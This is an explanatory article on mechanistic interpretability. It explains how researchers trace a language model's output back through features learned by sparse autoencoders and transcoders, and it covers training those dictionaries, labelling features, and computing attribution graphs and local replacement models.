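# Tracing a neural network's output back through learned features, and where the tracing fails

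## What it means to trace an output back through a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, step by step and in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Backward tracing is one of its methods. A researcher picks one output, such as the word a language model produced after a particular prompt, and finds the internal quantities that directly made that output more or less likely. The researcher then finds what influenced each of those quantities, and repeats this step until the trace reaches the words of the prompt. The quantities are usually *features*, which are directions in the network's internal activity identified by a second, separately trained model. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches something a person can describe, such as "Michael Jordan" or "the next word is a sport".

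Researchers have to search for the steps because nobody designs them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Anyone with the model can inspect every weight, and the weights and the prompt together determine the model's scores for the next word exactly, but the weights aren't labeled with what they do.

### From a prompt to a score

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of them that later tracing work builds on, which is roughly as follows.

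Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector that the model keeps at each token position. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model's layers run in order. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. So the residual stream at any point is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

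Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several *heads* working in parallel. For each position, a head computes an *attention pattern*, a set of weights for how much to take from that position and each earlier one. It then computes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ and $v_j$ is what the head extracts at $j$. The head uses separate parameters to calculate where to take information from and what to copy. A researcher can therefore hold the attention pattern fixed and study the copying alone, and much of backward tracing depends on this.

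The MLP part works within one position. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix to get the values of its *neurons*, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each value (the simplest one sets negative values to zero), multiplies the results by a second matrix to get a vector of the original size, and adds that vector to the stream.

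After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

All this adding is what gives tracing a foothold. If $u$ is the row of the last matrix that belongs to the token "basketball", and if one sets aside a rescaling step called normalisation, then

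$$\text{logit} = u\cdot e + u\cdot c_1 + u\cdot c_2 + \dots$$

where $e$ is the embedding at the final position and each $c_k$ is what one attention or MLP part added there. The score splits exactly into one contribution per part. The first term is the shortest route through the model, straight from embedding to logit, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often carries simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

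The other terms are less informative than they look. Learning that the MLP in layer 12 contributed three points to "basketball" explains very little. That MLP has thousands of neurons and does many unrelated things, so the explanation needs smaller parts.

### Circuits, and the trouble with neurons

The first traces used neurons, the obvious choice of unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. They called what they found *circuits*. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of neurons or directions (combinations of neurons) and the weights that connect them.

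One of their circuits detects curves. A curve-detecting neuron takes its input mainly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5-by-5 grid of weights. If the earlier detector has the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, and if it has the opposite orientation, the weights are negative. Another circuit spans several layers and recognises dog heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right, and the two inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. These claims can be checked, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. The follow-up article *Curve Circuits* (2021) went beyond prediction by building an artificial curve detector, with weights set by hand to follow the algorithm read off from the real circuit. Its responses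 came close to those of the real neurons over a range of curve sizes and orientations.

But many neurons couldn't be interpreted this way. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. They make tracing especially difficult. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which no one can consider separately. Such neurons were not rare. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the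 older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. That was in 2023, and researchers now have better tools.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the activity is a point in a plane. Two properties can have perpendicular directions and not interfere with each other. Five properties can't all be perpendicular, but their directions can be spaced 72 degrees apart. When one property is present at strength 1, anything that reads along a neighbouring direction picks up a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31. A nonlinearity with a threshold can filter that out, provided the properties are *sparse*, meaning that two of them seldom occur together. A space of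 $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn this trick. They trained networks to squeeze a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the numbers were nearly always nonzero, the networks kept as many as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. As the numbers were more often zero, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements. Networks without a nonlinearity never stored more numbers than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons may also have other causes. A network might use perpendicular directions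 that don't line up with its neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field, including Cammarata as a co-author of *Zoom In*, had misread its main examples from vision models. Still, most researchers based their next work on the superposition hypothesis.

For a while many researchers worked with larger parts instead. In *patching*, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies the activity of a whole attention head or layer from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. This shows whether the component matters, and it led to detailed accounts of some behaviours. A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". As with layer 12, the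 weakness is that a head or an MLP does many unrelated things across different texts, so its role in any one text is hard to isolate.

If a network has mixed properties together across its neurons, a second model (a "dictionary") might separate them into learned features. In 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that such features pinpointed the causes of behaviour on the Mary-and-John task more finely than earlier ways of dividing the model had. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the same approach to the image classifier with which the field began, whose polysemantic neurons had been the main obstacle for the original circuits project. From 2024 onward researchers built whole circuits out of learned features. In the most developed version, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company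 Anthropic traced outputs of a small 18-layer model and of a commercial one, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Working backwards from one output

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model put 65% probability on "basketball". To trace that answer, a researcher starts from the logit for "basketball" and looks for its direct causes, which are the features that affect it without acting through other features. Each feature's contribution, which can be negative, is its activation multiplied by the weight of its link to the logit. In a hypothetical case, a feature with an activation of 4 and a link of weight 0.5 adds 2 to the logit.

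The same step is then applied to each important cause. Its activity is also a sum of contributions from features in earlier layers, at the same position or earlier ones. The process repeats until it reaches the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, where the network's computation begins. Some branches stop sooner, at activity that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In practice, software computes the links in bulk and has to discard most of them, because there may be millions even for a short prompt.

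For the Michael Jordan prompt, two main paths remain. One explains why the answer is a sport. It starts from the tokens "plays" and "sport", runs through features for saying the name of a sport, and raises the output scores for "basketball", "football" and other sports together. The other explains why the sport is basketball. It starts from "Michael Jordan", runs through basketball features, and raises the score for "basketball" while lowering the one for "football".

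Such a trace shows which of the features active on the prompt produced the output, and in what order. A list of the active features is much easier to get, because the dictionary provides it directly, but it shows only what the network represents. The list has on the order of a hundred features at each token position.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives an example of why knowing which features are active is not enough to explain an output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and features for Texas are active along the way. This activity fits two explanations equally well. The model may reason in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, with the Texas features contributing nothing to the answer. Telling these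 apart requires measuring how much of the "Austin" score came through the Texas features and how much came by other routes.

A list of active features also doesn't show how the causes are arranged. "Sport" features and "Michael Jordan" features are both active before "basketball", and the list would be the same whether one group drove the other or the two acted in parallel. The trace shows them acting in parallel, and Ameisen and colleagues checked this by intervening in the original network. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a much smaller one on the other group. A trace is a hypothesis until it is tested this way, because it runs through a stand-in for the network in which dictionary features replace the MLPs, and the stand-in may reach the right answer in a different way from the original.

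### One prompt or every prompt

The curve circuit explains how InceptionV1 detects curves in general, because the network applies the same weights between its curve detectors to every image. The basketball trace covers only one prompt. It includes only the features that were active on that prompt, and it treats the attention patterns from that prompt as fixed. It doesn't show whether the model would handle a question about a tennis player, or even the same question in different words, in the same way.

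Part of the link between two features is the same on every prompt and can be read directly from the network's weights. This part runs straight through the residual stream, and its weight depends only on what the first feature writes there and what the second one reads. The part that runs through attention heads changes with the attention patterns. Even the fixed weights are an unreliable general account of how features interact, because millions of features share one residual stream and nearly every pair has some weight between them. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them can be large and yet never affect anything the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

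Scaling each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together gave a more sensible list of connections. But some connections with tiny weights now rank high because their two features often appear in the same texts. The method also misses inhibition: if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so an important connection drops off the list. There was more success with the addition of two-digit numbers, a domain narrow enough to examine the features over the full range of problems. For most behaviour nobody can enumerate the inputs like that, so a general claim has to rest on traces of many prompts, chosen so that the traces could have conflicted.

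Whichever kind of explanation a researcher wants, the trace may fail to supply it because of a fault in the tool or a difficulty in the task itself. If a chain breaks off because the dictionary has no feature for some concept the network used, the tool is at fault, and a larger or better-trained dictionary may fix it. But the network may have reached its answer through thousands of small contributions with no shorter summary, or two quite different accounts of the computation may fit the evidence equally well. Any search for an explanation would face these problems, whatever parts it used. Some of the trouble may even lie in the idea of a circuit, since *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what counts as one. The failed graphs can look the same in all these cases, but only a fault in the tool is a reason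 to train a better dictionary.

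## Choosing and training the features

Every trace depends on a dictionary of features, trained beforehand on records of the network's activity over a large amount of text. Three kinds of dictionary are in common use. Their formulas look similar, and their differences matter mostly when a researcher later tries to link one feature to the next.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activity from a few features. Take the vector $x$ that the network holds at one layer and one token position, with $n$ entries. The SAE computes

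$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

where $a$ lists the activations of $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most of them to zero. Each feature has two vectors of its own. Its row of $W_{enc}$, the encoder vector, determines when the feature is active. Its column of $W_{dec}$, the decoder vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, a typical SAE has 73,728 features.

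In its original form, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which forces the SAE to rebuild each vector from a handful of directions. Without the second term, an SAE with so many features could copy its input perfectly and learn nothing useful. Ideally, the directions that rebuild the vectors with the least activity are also the ones the network uses, but the loss does not guarantee this.

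The second term, the L1 penalty, also makes activations too small, a problem that an Anthropic research update calls shrinkage. Suppose a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 is present at strength 4, and $\lambda$ is 1. If its activation is $a$, the loss is $(4-a)^2 + a$, which is lowest at $a = 3.5$. Newer SAEs avoid this by determining separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and zeroes those below. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries with a direct penalty on the number of active features. That number averaged over tokens, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity.

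SAEs pose a problem for tracing because each one describes activity at a single point in the network and leaves out the computation between points. If one SAE covers the input of an MLP layer and another covers its output, a feature in the first affects thousands of neurons, each neuron applies its nonlinearity, and a feature in the second depends on a mixture of the results. The effect of the first feature on the second therefore depends on the activity of all those neurons on that prompt.

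*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input might show that this feature drives some later feature. It can't show whether English surnames would drive the later feature too, or whether there are texts where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one isn't. Averaging over many inputs loses the information about which connection mattered on which input.

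### Transcoders

The remedy that Dunefsky and colleagues explored keeps nearly the same architecture and changes the target. A transcoder reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and tries to predict that layer's output:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. The transcoder's features now stand in for the neurons and their nonlinearity. Each feature still has a nonlinearity of its own, but what it receives from earlier features is a plain sum. If $s$ is a feature in an earlier layer, with decoder vector $d_s$, and $t$ is a feature in a later layer, with encoder vector $e_t$, then the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ at the same token position is

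$$a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is the fixed weight of a link that runs straight through the residual stream.

Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature most, without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

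Changing the target might have made the features harder to understand. To check, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE at the same layer of Pythia-410M, an open research model. They judged the features in shuffled order, without knowing where each came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The difference means little with samples this small, but there's no sign that transcoder features are harder to understand.

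Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, and describing that part with sparse features wastes them. A *skip transcoder* therefore adds a linear term $W_{skip}\,x$, computed directly from the layer's input, to its output. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this term lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity.

### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder at each layer, the same concept tends to appear repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that in many models the residual stream vector gets much longer as it passes through the layers. A contribution of fixed size then becomes a smaller share of the vector, so later layers have to amplify any information the model still uses.

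A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of the whole chain. A feature at layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ there, as an ordinary transcoder feature does:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

But it can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The prediction for the MLP output $y^\ell$ therefore sums over the features of all layers up to $\ell$:

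$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training covers all the layers at once and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher picks. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features and, unlike L1, puts little pressure on the strong ones to shrink. Including the decoder's length closes a loophole. Without it, a feature could escape the penalty by having a tiny activation and an enormous decoder vector.

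This penalty also explains why a CLT merges features that repeat across layers. A strongly active feature adds about 1 to the penalty no matter how many layers it writes to, whereas ten features doing the same job in ten layers would add about 10.

A CLT produces shorter traces than per-layer transcoders. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The seven-step Copenhagen chain collapsed into features at layer 1. Shorter chains are easier to read, and they have fewer steps where a feature missing from the dictionary could break them. On a prompt given to Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues also found that a CLT needed fewer features than per-layer transcoders to account for any given share of the influence on the output. However, the original network may actually go through the steps that the CLT skips, and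 the loss does not penalize that mismatch.

### How closely the features match the network

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on both of their models. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 (the average number of features active per token) of 88. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. The Haiku CLT therefore had nearly twice the error, despite having more features and more of them active per token. Larger CLTs did better on both models, though they tend to split general features into narrower ones.

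A stricter test replaces every MLP layer with the CLT's predictions and checks whether the resulting replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's. With the largest 18-layer CLT, the tokens matched on 50% of prompts. The researchers kept only prompts where the original model got the next token right with less than 80% confidence. This removes the many tokens that almost any model could guess, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. The test is also strict because each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. In an outside replication on GPT-2 small, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy with an L0 of 79.

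Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) scored better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and automated measures of interpretability, and both scored much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations removed. These comparisons are probably more useful than the absolute figures when choosing a dictionary.

Low error is only weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated vectors with 100 entries, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred far more often than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance.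 Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all of them were equally common. The other three still found almost none, though they explained 67% of the variance. These percentages don't carry over to Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs, which are transcoders and reconstruct better than that. The difficulty does carry over, because nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check a dictionary against. Recovery can be measured directly only on artificial data, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a ready-made benchmark for it with 16,000 synthetic features.

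### Training a dictionary, or downloading one

To train a CLT, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the input and output of every MLP layer, shuffles the records token by token, and fits the CLT to them. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made results significantly worse. They used about 3 billion tokens to train their largest CLT for an 18-layer model and 16 billion for their largest Haiku CLT.

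A common failure is the *dead feature*, which never becomes active and so never learns anything. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a recipe that guards against this. It sets the starting biases so that roughly 10,000 features are active on each input, raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the whole run, and adds a very small penalty on features that stay inactive. It also suggests $c = 4$ for the tanh penalty and a default learning rate of 0.0002. According to the forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most people ignored the recipe because it came without code or benchmarks. The open training library SAELens now supports it.

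A CLT needs a lot of memory and compute mainly because of its decoders. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later layer, so the average feature has about half as many vectors as the model has layers. Each vector is as long as the residual stream is wide. A 2-million-feature CLT for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B therefore has about 60 billion decoder weights, more than twenty times the size of the model itself.

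Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training this CLT on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, they estimated 3,844 hours with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. Per-layer transcoders need much less compute for the same number of features. But a CLT needs fewer features to perform equally well, and with equal compute it did better on some measures and about the same on others.

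Groups outside the large companies can now afford the smaller runs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for training CLTs and used it to train one on Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s (136 chip-hours), with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and 300 million tokens of text.

The recorded activity for that run would have filled about 20 terabytes. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing them cut this to around 4 terabytes. The rounding introduces a 12.5% error, which is at least as large as the total error of the best 18-layer CLT, if the two measures are comparable. A library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, avoids storing the activity by recomputing it during training, which is slower if the same data is used several times.

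Most people who want to trace an output don't need to train anything. The standard open tool is *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), which loads a model together with a ready-made dictionary, builds the graph and lets the user change features to test it. With Gemma 2 2B it runs on the free processors that Google's Colab service offers. It also runs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, with no installation. The main open transcoders are these:

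| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B only |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | yes, from BluelightAI |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | none listed | yes |

The gap in the Gemma 3 row is probably due to the size of CLTs. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. Newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 have SAEs on Neuronpedia, but a trace that uses SAEs still has to pass through the MLP nonlinearity.

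### How far to trust a label

A trained feature is a pair of vectors with no name. To label it, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which it is most active, and sometimes at the output tokens it promotes. With millions of features, software has to do most of the labeling and also score the labels. High scores may not mean that the dictionary has found concepts the network learned.

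Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that conclusion by applying the procedure to networks with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several random versions. One was the model before training. Others had their weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either throughout or everywhere except in the token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

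They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each one. They then gave the model texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap was smaller in larger models.

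The control suggests why a random network can have features that are easy to explain. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and words are sparse, since any particular one is absent from most texts. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active on one word. The label "active on this word" is then accurate, even though the network never learned anything about the word. Heap and colleagues left open whether random networks only preserve the sparse structure of text or also add to it.

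Measuring the range of tokens that activate each feature separated the trained models from the random ones better. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models, features at every depth stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The standard score doesn't capture this difference.

Korznikov and colleagues studied the same question using a trained network and a partly random dictionary. They fixed some of the SAE's vectors at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also scored close to normal ones on tests of finding and editing specific concepts.

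This result is less serious than it seems, at least for the version in which the decoder vectors could move. That version let each vector turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which in a space with 2,304 dimensions is enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction. Still, the score dropped by only 0.03 under this constraint, so it is a poor guide to whether training found the right directions.

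Both experiments used SAEs, but transcoder features get their labels in the same way, so the same caution applies to them. A good score means that the label predicts where the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the feature is a step in something the network learned to do. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same measurements on a randomised copy of the model, and anyone who reports label scores for a new dictionary should probably do that. A trace provides some further evidence about a label because it shows the feature's causes and effects, and a label that doesn't fit them is suspect.

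Even an accurate description of when a feature is active can mislead about what the feature does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature used in addition detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is an early step in the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled it as representing sums that end in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the texts where it was active. They corrected the label by plotting the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This isn't possible for, say, a feature involved in refusing harmful requests.

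## Computing the links backwards from an output

Once researchers have a dictionary of features, they assign each link a number for how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. The method depends mostly on the kind of dictionary. With SAEs, they use gradients to estimate how the original network would respond if a feature changed. With transcoders, they build a simplified stand-in for the network on one prompt and compute links that are exact for the stand-in but not for the original network.

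### Estimating effects through SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the SAE procedure and tested it on how language models choose between singular and plural verbs. The procedure starts from a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt), and a metric $M$ that measures the behaviour, in this case the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is".

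The *indirect effect* of a feature is the change in the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with that one feature set to its value from the patch prompt:

$$\text{IE}(a) = M(x_{clean} \mid a \leftarrow a_{patch}) - M(x_{clean})$$

This is ordinary patching applied to a single feature. Suppose a feature for plural nouns is inactive on "The teacher" and has an activation of 3 on "The teachers". The experiment sets the feature's activation to 3 while the model runs on "The teacher". If the metric rises a lot, the feature pushes the model towards "are".

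Measuring every effect this way would take a separate run of the model for each feature. For Gemma 2 2B, Marks and colleagues used three SAEs in each of 26 layers, with around 100 active features per SAE, which comes to nearly 8,000 active features at every token position. So they estimate the effects instead. The simplest estimate, known as attribution patching, is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{clean}} (a_{patch}-a_{clean})$$

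The first factor is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when $a$ changes slightly. The second is the size of the change in $a$ between the two prompts. Two forward passes, one per prompt, supply the activations. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training a network, supplies the gradients for all the features at once.

The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate it has on the clean prompt. The MLP neurons, attention patterns and normalisation between a feature and the output are all nonlinear, so this rate can change. As a toy case, suppose that $M = \max(0, a-1)$ and that $a$ goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and an important feature disappears from the trace. Swapping the two prompts makes the estimate overstate the effect, because the gradient at 3 is 1,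 which gives an estimate of −3 when the true effect is −2.

*Integrated gradients* reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{ig}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a_{clean}+(1-\alpha)a_{patch}}\right)(a_{patch}-a_{clean})$$

Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the toy case, this means taking the gradient at 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the first seven points and 0 at the last three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

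Integrated gradients requires more computation than the simple estimate. It uses ten gradients instead of one, and the software can't average over an early feature and a later one that depends on it in the same pass, so the extra computation grows with both $N$ and the depth of the network. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did significantly better.

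### Error terms, nodes and edges

An SAE never rebuilds a vector perfectly. Marks and colleagues handle this by writing the vector as its reconstruction plus whatever is missing:

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, $b$ is the decoder's bias and $\varepsilon$ is the error. They substitute the right-hand side for $x$ while the model is running. This changes none of the model's numbers, but it makes the features and the error part of the calculation, so the backward pass produces gradients for both. The error at each SAE counts as one node, so a trace can show how much of the behaviour depends on activity that the SAE failed to capture.

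Computing the error $\varepsilon$ in the natural way, as $x$ minus the reconstruction, gives every feature a gradient of exactly zero, because any change a feature makes to the reconstruction causes an equal and opposite change in $\varepsilon$. The remedy is a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant during the backward pass. This disrupts the gradients for earlier layers, so Marks and colleagues copy the gradient from the SAE's output straight to its input.

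To choose the nodes, they average each node's estimated effect over a set of prompt pairs and keep those whose average exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value. Then they estimate the edges. The edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ is the effect on the metric that $u$ has by changing $d$ directly, with every node in between held at its clean value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial M}{\partial d}\cdot\left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\right|_{\text{nodes between fixed}}(u_{patch}-u_{clean})$$

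A second threshold, $T_E$, determines which edges stay. Researchers set both thresholds by hand, partly to get a graph small enough to read. For one task in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, both in units of the metric.

How effects are averaged across prompts depends on the data. If all the prompts follow one template, each token position plays the same role in every prompt, so the same feature at the third and fifth tokens can be two separate nodes. In free text the positions don't correspond, so the procedure adds up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging, and the graph no longer shows where in the text a feature mattered. If there is no natural second prompt to supply patch values, the researcher sets features to zero instead.

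The circuits can be small. When everything outside the circuit was set to its average activity, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the verb behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. However, these figures make the circuits look somewhat better than they are. The test skipped the first third of the layers, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. The circuits also included error nodes, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the models.

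For prompts like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that left a circuit of only 86 nodes in Pythia-70M. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause in the middle, and others promote the matching verb form. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase in the middle, such as "The secretaries near the cars", shared over 85% of its features with this one. However, the 86-node circuit reproduced only 21% of the model's performance.

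### Building the local replacement model

Transcoders make it possible to get rid of the approximation, provided that the researcher also fixes everything else that is nonlinear between one feature and the next. Ameisen and colleagues do this by building a *local replacement model* for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which normalisation divides each vector.
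2. Replace every MLP layer with transcoder features.
3. Add the reconstruction error, which is the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction, to each layer's output as a constant vector.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

The local replacement model has exactly the same internal activity and output as the original model on this prompt. Step 3 guarantees this match even if the transcoder is useless, because the errors supply whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. On another prompt, the recorded errors and attention patterns would be wrong.

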